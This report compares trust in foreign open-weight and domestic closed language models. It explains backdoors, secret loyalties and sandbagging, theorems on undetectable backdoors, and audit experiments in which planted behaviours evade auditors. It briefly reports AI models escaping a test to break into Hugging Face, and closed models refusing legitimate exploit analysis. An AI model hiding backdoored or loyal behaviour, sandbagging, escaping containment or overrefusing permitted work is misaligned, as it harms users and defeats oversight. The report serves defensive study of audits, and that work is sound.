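# Foreign Open-Weight AI Models and Domestic Closed Ones: What an Adopter Can Trust

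## The two kinds of model and what trusting each one involves

An organisation that wants to use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, has two main options. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to run, or pay for access to a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private and processes the text that customers send. For example, a hospital in the United States might want a model to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model it could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while the strongest closed models came from American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The hospital, as the adopter, can choose between a model from a company it may distrust, which its own staff can run offline and examine,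 and a model from a domestic company, which it cannot examine and which the company can change or withdraw.

The debate over this choice dates from January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. R1's capability and low cost shocked investors. The chip maker Nvidia then had the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history (Stanford HAI, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). For most organisations, the choice was still theoretical. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is surely too strong, but they contrast R1 with Chinese models of mid-2026 that can do many of the coding tasks for which companies pay Anthropic.

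### What the hospital receives

A language model calculates a probability for every word fragment that could come next in a text. To do this, software converts the text so far into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights or parameters, stored in a file. It then picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The developer starts with random weights and runs a training program that adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts and answers well. No single weight stands for "summarise faithfully" or "mention allergies", so people can't read a weight file the way they read an ordinary program's source code.

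A download normally holds the weights, a description of the architecture (the order in which the calculation uses them), code for running the model, and a licence. The download is also large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts that model in the class of three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is about three terabytes, all of which must fit in the memory of specialised chips for the model to run at a useful speed. Self-hosting means running the model on hardware that the hospital controls, with or without an internet connection. A hospital without the machines or staff for that needs somebody else to run the weights.

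The customer of a closed service receives an account and a contract. The hospital's software sends a request over the internet and gets a reply. Filters may also have shaped that reply, since vendors often place them before and after the model, and a customer cannot distinguish their effects from the model's own from outside the service.

### Open weights and open source

People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), calls this an imprecise shorthand, because developers do not usually release the training data or training code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires developers to publish the parameters and the complete code used to train and run the system under its *Open Source AI Definition* 1.0. They need not release all the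 training data, but they must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get any parts that are obtainable. The licence must allow use for any purpose.

The missing training data and code matter most when something looks wrong. Suppose the hospital notices its downloaded model recommending one brand of blood thinner more often than the evidence supports. Its engineers can use the weights to measure how often this happens and on which kinds of record, and they can try to correct it with further training. But they cannot find out the cause, because marketing copy in the training data, the preferences of the people who graded the model's answers, and a deliberate decision could all leave similar traces in the weights.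 In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that a model released this way is not really open and calls the practice "open distribution". He makes the same complaint about American and Chinese laboratories. A closed model's customer lacks the weights as well as the data and code.

### Hidden behaviour and the ways of looking for it

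The model might draft accurate letters for every patient except those whose records name one particular employer, and leave a drug allergy out of theirs. A few thousand test letters might not include any of these patients. This would be a hidden behaviour, which is something a model does under certain conditions that its users do not know about and ordinary testing does not show. Hidden behaviours can arise by accident. One that someone put there on purpose is a backdoor, and the input or circumstance that sets it off (here the employer's name) is the trigger. A hidden behaviour that serves a particular person, company or state is a secret loyalty.

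An auditor's ability to do anything about this depends on access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels of access that most later work uses. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs and study outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor also has the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) and the gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, to see whether dormant abilities surface. Grey-box access falls between these, for instance when a vendor reveals the probabilities behind each word but not the weights. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the source code, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

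Anyone with the hardware can carry out a white-box audit of the Chinese model, but hardly anyone outside the company can do so for the closed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of third-party assessment at leading AI companies, reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and even that is at the developer's discretion. This restriction isn't technically necessary. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they like on a closed model through an interface that prevents them from copying its weights. A single hospital lacks the leverage to demand this, though a government or a very large customer might have it. Outside-the-box access is scarce for both kinds of model, and downloading the weights doesn't provide it.

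Black-box testing is a poor way to find backdoors because there are far too many possible inputs to try. It is harder to say how much access to the weights helps an auditor, a question that both theorists and experimenters have studied. In their work, the sensitivity of an audit is the share of models with a hidden behaviour that it catches. A reference model is a version that the auditors believe to be clean and can compare with the suspect one.

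### Trusting a company and trusting a file

"Can we trust this model?" involves two kinds of trust, and an adopter can easily have one without the other. One is trust in the developer, which depends on whether its people are honest and competent, what their government can make them do, and whether they will keep their promises next year. The other is trust in the model itself, the particular set of weights that will process the hospital's records.

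An honest developer can release a compromised model, because developers train on enormous amounts of text from the web, and an outsider who slips the right documents into it might plant a backdoor that the company never notices. It is also possible for a model to be safe even though a hostile government controls its developer. If the hospital distrusts a developer, it has reason to inspect the model file more closely, but it can't determine what the file contains from that distrust alone.

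The two kinds of model also differ in when the customer has to trust the developer. Once the hospital has downloaded the weights, the developer can't change that copy. The hospital can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the file every morning to confirm that it hasn't changed, though this doesn't show whether the model was good to begin with. The hospital therefore still has to trust what the developer did before the release. A customer of a closed service never holds a copy of the model, so it has to rely entirely on the developer for every request as long as the contract runs.

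A hospital comparing the two offers therefore has four things to find out.

Either kind of model could have hidden behaviour, though people tend to ask about it with the foreign one. An employee of a domestic company could also plant a backdoor, and the company's customers would have no weights to search.

Update control is the power to change, restrict, replace or withdraw a model that others depend on. The vendor of a closed model has this power. Vendors may offer snapshots, which are dated versions they say they will keep unchanged for a stated time, but a customer who uses one is trusting the vendor to do so. If the hospital hosts a model itself, it has update control and must also fix any problems it finds.

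Every request to a closed service sends patient information to the vendor. A self-hosted model can keep that information in the building, provided that the software around the model doesn't send it out. Unlike the weights, which are only numbers, the harness that turns a model into an agent able to read files and run commands can open a network connection. Hanna Foerster, a security researcher at Cambridge, tells Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness. If the hospital uses an open-weight model through the Chinese developer's own website, patient information goes to the developer, as it would with any other foreign hosted service.

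The two kinds of model also differ in the redress available if a letter omits an allergy and a patient is harmed. A domestic vendor has signed a contract and can be sued in a domestic court, although the contract may limit what it owes. A foreign developer that gave its weights away may have promised the hospital nothing.

### The case for each

Supporters of the foreign open-weight model argue first that it gives the hospital independence. The hospital can test the exact version it will use, keep that version unchanged, run it offline, and continue using it whatever happens to the developer or to relations between the two countries. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that anyone can scrutinise an open system, whereas only the developer's own staff examine the inner workings of a closed one, and that open models can cost less in the long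 term than continually paying a vendor. It also describes a case in which a vendor's control hindered a user. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Hugging Face completed the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model.

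Supporters of the domestic closed model argue first that one identifiable company is responsible for it. That company builds, runs and maintains the model under the same law as the hospital. Brookings writes that keeping control gives the company "a strong incentive to invest heavily" in a product that it updates continuously and keeps within guardrails. The company can also tighten safeguards for all customers as soon as a new risk appears, whereas no one can recall a downloaded model and anyone can strip its safeguards. With the closed model, the hospital does not need a machine room or a team that understands neural networks, and it does not have to rely on its own inspection to catch a backdoor from a developer whose government might have wanted one.

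### Choices between the two

Few adopters have only these two offers in front of them. The table sets out the main arrangements for the American hospital.

| Arrangement | Who can examine the weights | Who can change or withdraw the model | Who handles patient records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic closed model as a service | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Foreign open weights, self-hosted | Anyone | The hospital | The hospital |
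| Foreign open weights on a domestic cloud | Anyone | The cloud company, though the hospital can take the same weights elsewhere | The cloud company |
| Foreign open weights that a domestic firm has trained further | Anyone, if the firm publishes its version | Whoever hosts it | Whoever hosts it |
| Closed weights inside the hospital's own facility | The vendor | The vendor, as far as the contract and the network connection allow | The hospital |
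| Domestic or allied open weights, self-hosted | Anyone | The hospital | The hospital |

Running the model on a domestic cloud keeps the hospital's data away from the foreign developer but doesn't change the model, so any hidden behaviour remains. The hospital must also trust the cloud company, because it cannot see directly which weights the company has loaded. These sometimes differ slightly from the originals. For example, the model that helped Hugging Face was a version of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that Nvidia had compressed by storing the weights less precisely. This kind of compression makes a model faster and may make it less accurate. It does not retrain the model, and Nvidia's name on the file is no evidence that anyone has removed hidden behaviour from it.

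Further training by a domestic firm changes a model's behaviour, sometimes also in ways the firm did not intend. Amazon warns that continuing to train open weights without the original data risks damaging basic abilities such as following instructions. Amazon has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells Nova Forge, a service that gives customers access to its Nova models at several stages of training so that they can blend their own data with Amazon's. This is another arrangement between open and closed. Running closed weights on the customer's own premises removes most of the worry about data, but the customer still cannot inspect the weights because the vendor keeps them sealed.

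Open-weight models from domestic or allied developers became a serious option in late 2026. They seem to offer a way out of the dilemma, mainly because the adopter has less reason to distrust the developer. In October the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a one-trillion-parameter model, and advertised its "clear lineage from inception to release". Mistral trained it from scratch in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). An adopter has to take Mistral's word for the lineage, because the weights alone do not reveal it. On 1 December Amazon offered American customers a model that they could run on their own hardware and customise with their own data (*Introducing Amazon Ergo*, Amazon, 2026). Its licence lets users modify and redistribute the model free of charge if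 they keep to Amazon's acceptable-use policy, according to *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026). That condition alone puts Ergo outside the Open Source Initiative's definition. It is less certain how easily a hospital could run Ergo, because Amazon has optimised it for Amazon's own chips (*Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, Slashdot, 2026).

They are also somewhat less capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the best closed model publicly available 93 days earlier, and Ergo matched the best one available 177 days earlier. An American hospital that insists on domestic open weights would therefore be using a model about three months behind the Chinese one and about six months behind the best closed one.

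Which models are foreign, and so what trusting them involves, depends on the adopter's country. For a hospital in Lyon, Mistral Large 4 is domestic, and Claude and ChatGPT are as foreign as Kimi. All four are foreign to a hospital in Osaka, while Kimi, an open-weight model, is domestic to one in Shanghai. For adopters outside the United States, then, the usual American closed service comes from a foreign developer, its weights can't be held or inspected by the customer, and a foreign government can cut it off. Stanford HAI cites a 2026 export-control order that the US Commerce Department used to force Anthropic to take two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline.

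## What theory says inspection can and cannot establish

An adopter that holds a model's weights can examine them for as long as it likes, but how much can it learn that way? Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, took up an older version of this question, about software, in his Turing Award lecture. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) describes how he put a back door into a program whose source code contained no trace of it.

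### Clean source code, bugged program

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates this into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs and that people can barely read. The compiler is itself a program. Thompson's example is the C compiler, which is written in C, so anyone who builds a new version has to compile it with the binary of an older one.

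Thompson starts with two tricks. One is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material the programmer adds. The other is to leave information in a binary after deleting it from the source. Suppose programmers want the compiler to accept the symbol \v for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the resulting binary. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, because the installed binary already turns that symbol into 11. Every compiler they build from then on will handle vertical tabs correctly, although its source no longer contains the number.

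The attack combines the two. Thompson altered the compiler so that it added a password he knew whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a new compiler. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could delete both alterations from the source. Other people could then read the source of the login program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, recompile both, and still end up with a system that Thompson could enter as any user.

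Engineers can now avoid this attack by building their compilers in stages from a seed program small enough to check by hand. Nobody can do that with a large language model. Its training data and training code correspond roughly to the source, and its weights to the binary. Even if Moonshot AI published all its data and code, the hospital would have to repeat the training to confirm that they had produced the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no hospital could afford that. With the weights alone, it has a binary and no source. Its auditors might still hope to find a backdoor by inspecting the weights, since Thompson's backdoor was there in the binary for anyone able to read machine instructions.

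### Two theorems about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under certain conditions the auditors would fail. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, here a model that answers yes or no to loan applications. The company secretly keeps a key with which it can alter a few insignificant digits of any application and turn a refusal into an approval. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can tell the company's model from one that honest training would have produced. (An efficient method is, roughly, one whose running time does not explode as the model grows.)

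Their more general theorem applies to any classifier, provided the examiner can only send queries. It uses digital signatures, in which the signer signs messages with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The company builds a signature checker into the network alongside the real classifier. The checker treats the last few digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest. On ordinary applications the check fails and the classifier answers normally. If the check succeeds, the checker overrides the classifier and gives the answer the company wants. The bank can't forge a signature, so it could send applications for years without finding one on which the doctored model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography needs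 the same assumption.

Having the weights might let the bank notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide from someone who can look inside the network. The bank could then reject the model, but it still could not find an application that sets off the backdoor.

The theorem for an examiner who holds the weights is much narrower. It covers networks with a single hidden layer that use a method called random Fourier features. Such a network answers yes or no according to the sign of

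w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)),

where x is the application written as a list of numbers. Training sets only the w's. The g's are lists of random numbers that the trainer draws at the start and never changes. A dishonest trainer draws them so that, for some secret list k, nearly every g·k comes out very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application then shifts the cosines by half a cycle, which reverses their signs, and the refusal becomes an approval. No efficient method can tell these g's from honest random ones, even given all the weights and the training data, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another design with one hidden layer, random ReLU networks. There they assume that it is hard to detect a group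 of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

In both designs the trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could demand the data, the code and proof that the company ran the code on the data, and still receive a backdoored model. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the Fourier version with ordinary scientific software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026), and their statistical tests detected no difference from clean models.

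### How far the theorems reach

The theorem about weights does not show that anyone could hide a backdoor from white-box auditors in a model like Kimi. The networks it covers have one hidden layer whose random values the trainer leaves unchanged, whereas developers train a language model's many layers together. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and note that trainers normally adjust a network's random starting values. It also needs inputs that someone can change by a tiny amount, which is not possible with words. Even where the theorem applies, the backdoor may give the key holder little advantage. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key to the Fourier version can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

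Later researchers have relaxed some of these limits, but their results do not cover ordinary language models. Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors in deep networks, and no method can reliably detect these backdoors, however long it runs. The networks must begin with a fixed random layer, and the remaining layers must neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between inputs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee for pre-trained image classifiers.

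Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) cover language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, but they assume that even honest developers put their models through indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so thoroughly that two with the same behaviour look alike. This obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. They also assume a suitable method of hiding messages in ordinary text, and they call their constructions "purely theoretical".

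How the backdoor got into the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who installs a backdoor only by labelling training examples, so that the model learns to misbehave on those that contain the trigger. Because this training learns the trigger's rule from labelled examples, an examiner with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the process and recover the rule. The attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

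Kaneko tested this on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended only on whether the number in one position was large, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the examiner's models reached 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sets of models scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

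This helps against an outsider who poisons an honest developer's data, but only if the examiner has examples of the trigger. Those examples don't come with the weights, so examiners get them from people who try to provoke bad behaviour or from past incidents. In one experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers from the weights alone. The method worked well when the trigger combined a few strings of text, but usually failed when it needed ten.

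The result is less reassuring about a hostile developer, who can write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites earlier work that did this with cryptographic circuits in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, so that nobody without the key could trigger the backdoor. An auditor might still notice that something strange was there. So for ordinary language models, nobody has proved either that a developer can hide a backdoor from people who hold the weights or that those people can always find it.

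### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An adopter might be able to remove a backdoor that it can't detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a reply to the 2022 paper with two of the same authors, compares this to handwashing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there aren't any.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gets 15 per cent of sums wrong, and nobody knows which. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. The u's cancel. Each request fails about 15 per cent of the time, so all three answers will be right more than half the time. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct.

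Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work on models when the right answers follow a simple pattern. For example, if the right answers lie close to a linear function, the defender can query the model at random points on a line through the input it cares about and extrapolate from the results. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one person gains nothing, because the defender never queries the model about that person. The method needs only queries, so customers of a closed service could use it too.

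The hospital's task doesn't have that kind of pattern. Nobody knows how to work out the correct discharge letter for one patient from the letters for randomly chosen others. The 2024 paper leaves open whether the approach extends to broader kinds of data and whether having the weights would help.

An adopter could also check each input as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has the weights and must decide whether a given input is the trigger. They prove that this is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for the class of all functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Their defence suits settings where the attacker can modify the model only once, which include downloaded files but not hosted services.

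In practice, attempts to remove backdoors from language models have had mixed results. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight kinds of backdoor in six models, training the models to ignore one trigger at a time. This sometimes disabled other backdoors too. In one Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that made a model print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) presents a more direct method, but it assumes that the defender already knows the trigger.

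### What a clean audit is worth

An audit can still make a backdoor less likely, and it is possible to calculate by how much. Let p be the probability, before any audit, that the foreign model has a backdoor. Let s be the sensitivity of the audit, and suppose that the auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean result can then come about in two ways. Either the model is clean, which has probability 1 − p, or it has a backdoor that the auditors missed, which has probability p(1 − s). Together these come to 1 − ps, so the probability of a backdoor after a clean audit is

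p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Now suppose the alternative is a domestic closed model that the hospital cannot audit, and let q be the probability that this one has a backdoor. Setting the expression above equal to q and solving for s gives the sensitivity at which the two models are equally risky in this respect:

s = (p − q) / (p(1 − q)).

If p = 2% and q = 0.5%, the audit would have to catch about 75% of backdoors to bring the foreign model's probability of having one down to the domestic model's. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Out of 10,000 foreign models, 200 would have a backdoor. The audit would catch 151 of them and miss 49, so 49 of the 9,849 models that passed, or 0.5%, would have one. If the audit caught only 30% of backdoors, the probability after a clean audit would be 1.4%. If it caught 90%, the probability would be 0.2%, well below the domestic model's.

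The table gives the sensitivity required for other illustrative values.

| Foreign model's prior (p) | Domestic prior (q) of 0.1% | Domestic prior (q) of 0.5% | Domestic prior (q) of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 50% | No audit needed |
| 2% | 95% | 75% | 51% |
| 5% | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% | 91% |

When both priors are small, the required sensitivity is close to 1 − q/p, so it depends almost entirely on their ratio. Someone who thinks backdoors are ten times rarer than in the example, with p = 0.2% and q = 0.05%, still needs an audit that catches 75% of them. The hospital therefore has to judge how many times more likely the foreign developer's model is to have a backdoor than the domestic vendor's. The hospital in Osaka, for which both developers are foreign, might judge the two models equally likely to have one, and then even a poor audit would favour the model it can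 examine.

False alarms hardly change how far a clean result can be trusted, but they make an alarm much harder to interpret. If the auditors in the example wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, they would raise 490 false alarms alongside the 151 real ones, so about three quarters of the models they rejected would be clean.

The formula also assumes that neither model changes. If the domestic vendor replaced its model six times and each version independently had a 0.5% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one version did would be about 3%. Assuming independence overstates the risk because the same people make every version, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 0.5% and 3%. A hospital that downloaded each new release of the foreign model would face the same problem and would have to pay for a new audit each time.

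Repeating a weak audit helps only if later audits can catch backdoors that earlier ones missed. If each audit caught half of all backdoors and the misses were independent, two audits would catch 75% and five would catch 97%. But if the auditors all used one method, which always found half of the possible backdoors and never found the other half, a hundred audits would catch only 50%. At p = 2%, a model that had passed all hundred would still have a 1% chance of containing a backdoor.

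There are good reasons to expect shared blind spots like this. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) proves that, under very general conditions, no detection method can work without assumptions about the attack or the data. An attacker who knows the usual method can design a backdoor that violates its assumptions. The backdoor that Choudhary and colleagues put into image classifiers largely escaped three detectors that all work by trying to reconstruct the trigger. So tests by thousands of people who downloaded a model are weaker evidence than they sound, unless the testers used different methods. Only experiments with planted backdoors can give realistic values for s.

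### One public file or a private service

A backdoor's usefulness to an attacker differs between open-weight and closed models because they reach their users in different ways. The comparison so far has treated it as equal.

Everyone who downloads an open-weight release gets the same file, and the hospital can confirm this by comparing its copy's fingerprint with other people's. If the file contains a backdoor, every university, security company and rival developer with a copy has the backdoor too, and any of them might find it, even if it was never meant to harm them. Auditors in 2031 could still examine the 2026 file, using methods that nobody has invented yet. Something similar happened with XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. In February 2024, a contributor calling himself Jia Tan added a backdoor that let the holder of a private key run commands on other people's machines. Andres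 Freund, a software developer, discovered it the following month in software that anyone could download.

Weights are much harder to read than code, and a backdoor that someone could find in theory may stay hidden for years. But because the file doesn't change, it also helps after something has gone wrong. Although it is then too late to protect the first patient, a hospital that has kept the weights and a record of its requests can rerun the request that produced a dangerous letter, show the result to outsiders, and give auditors the example trigger that Kaneko's method needs.

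With a hosted service, the vendor could send one customer's requests to a different model for an afternoon and then delete that model. It wouldn't need a trigger in the weights to target that customer, because each request arrives with the customer's account details. The customer would have its own record of requests and replies but couldn't rerun the requests on the model that answered them. Its earlier tests would apply to whichever model was answering at the time, and hosted models do change. Even auditors given white-box access at the vendor's offices would need some proof that the weights they examined were the ones serving this customer. The vendor's employees might disclose the switch, and a court might obtain any internal records that survived, but the customer itself would hold very little evidence of it.

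A trigger can single out a victim just as well. In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company that builds a model to screen tax returns and gives it two secret lists. The model always passes the returns of people on one list and marks people on the other for auditing. The model that omits allergies for the patients of one employer works in a similar way, since every hospital could have an identical copy and only one town's patients would be in danger.

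The objection is correct, and the hospital shouldn't assume that it is safe because it has the same file as everyone else. But targeting someone through a released file is harder than through a hosted service. The attacker has to choose the victim before the release and identify them by something that will appear in the model's input, and can't correct a mistake afterwards. A trigger that works with a secret key would let the attacker choose later, but the attacker would then have to get the triggering text in front of the hospital's model, perhaps in a referral letter that would stay in the hospital's records.

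The victim also has an advantage in searching for a trigger. A hospital can't try every possible text, but it knows its own name, its town and its patients' main employers. It can take a few hundred records, swap these details for others, and see whether the letters change in ways they shouldn't. This would miss a trigger made from an unusual combination of details, and theory offers little help with those. Christiano and colleagues describe defences that work only if the trigger is random, and they note that an attacker who can choose the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable. A customer of a closed service can run the same test, but the test can't detect a vendor that selects its victim by account, because every version of the record would go to the same altered model.

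## Experiments in which auditors look for planted behaviour

Nobody can measure an audit's sensitivity on released models, because nobody knows which of them have a hidden behaviour. Researchers therefore plant one. They take an ordinary open-weight model, train it a little further until it misbehaves under conditions they choose, and give it to auditors who don't know those conditions. The auditors may be people or language models with tools. The researchers know what they planted, so they can count how often the auditors find it.

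Experimenters can also count false alarms, but only if they include some models with no planted behaviour, and several of these experiments did not. Without that count, an auditor who called every model suspicious would be credited with catching every planted behaviour.

### Auditors who can only ask questions

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much an auditor can discover through queries alone. They gave three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, a secret loyalty to one politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, each model encouraged the user to act on them, even through violence or sabotage. The models did this in at most 2.5% of conversations that involved the same politician but no extreme views, and in at most 1% of those that involved a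 different politician.

Auditors may already have some idea of what to look for, so Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit at five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Responses that gave the loyalty away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the circumstances that set this loyalty off | 0% |
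| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | Both the circumstances and the name | 18% (7B model only, all techniques together) |

At each level, the auditors used five techniques. They asked the model directly, wrote the opening words of its answer or of its private notes, had it continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and had it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level. At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 responses from the three models revealed the loyalty, even when the auditor knew what triggered it. Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model, did no better at these levels.

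These percentages are shares of responses, not of models, so the result at level 4 is better than it looks. Direct questions drew revealing answers 10% to 17% of the time on each model, so 30 questions drew at least three such answers from every model. A hospital could supply the names itself. If it worried about the Chinese state, it could list 200 officials, ministries and companies and ask 30 questions about each, which is only 6,000 prompts. It could test a closed model the same way with American names.

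The hard part would be deciding which answers to believe. Lamerton and Roger checked every suspicious response by hand, already knowing what had been planted. In the Petri conversations at level 5, an unmodified copy of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, compared with 40% for the copy with the planted loyalty. An auditor needs to ask the same questions about other politicians, and preferably of other models, before treating an apparent confession as evidence.

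Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, read random samples of 100 training conversations and rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how worrying it looked. When one in eight conversations was part of the attack, seven got the top rating, and five of those were part of the attack. When the share was one in 32, three got the top rating, and one of those was part of the attack. These numbers are tiny, but a single real example would be enough to start an investigation. Neither kind of adopter has the training data, but a customer could ask a vendor whether anyone has checked it this way.

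### Human teams with access to the weights

The best-known comparison of auditors with and without the weights comes from Anthropic. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to the weights succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. But the successful teams also had the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with only what comes with a downloaded model.

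Auditors did badly in a harder game that involved sandbagging, or doing worse on a test than one could. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two sandbagged on some tests and three were clean. A team of three or four people had to identify which versions sandbagged. They had 160 person-hours, access to the models' internal activity, and a weaker model that they knew to be clean.

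The team judged one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three clean models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Most of the false alarms came from reading transcripts and trying out prompts, because the clean models had harmless oddities that looked like evidence of sandbagging. Probes, which are simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations, did better, correctly flagging one sandbagger on many of the tests. But they also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

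The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed the model the team had missed. But training sometimes improved the clean models too, and the final score was only two out of five. Taylor and colleagues don't offer a detection rate, given that the experiment had one team and so few models.

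The training result may matter more to an adopter than the score, because training removed the sandbagging whether or not anyone had identified it, much as the handwashing in Goldwasser and colleagues' comparison removes germs that nobody has seen. As a precaution, the hospital could train a downloaded model on a few correct examples of its own work. Training removed the sandbagging only when the examples came from the same task, however, and Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging that arose in another way might be harder to remove.

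### Looking inside compared with asking better questions

Games with human teams are slow, and a team can't replay one after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the people with an AI auditor, again Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to test it on. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained to be less likely to reveal that behaviour. The behaviours include slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

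The auditor could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The auditor did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box ones, in which a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts:

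- having the suspect model continue plain text (58.0%)
- having it write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%)
- supplying the first words of its answers (51.6%)

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder groups, they lowered it by about four points. One white-box tool, which adds a pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because the models then reported faults they didn't have.

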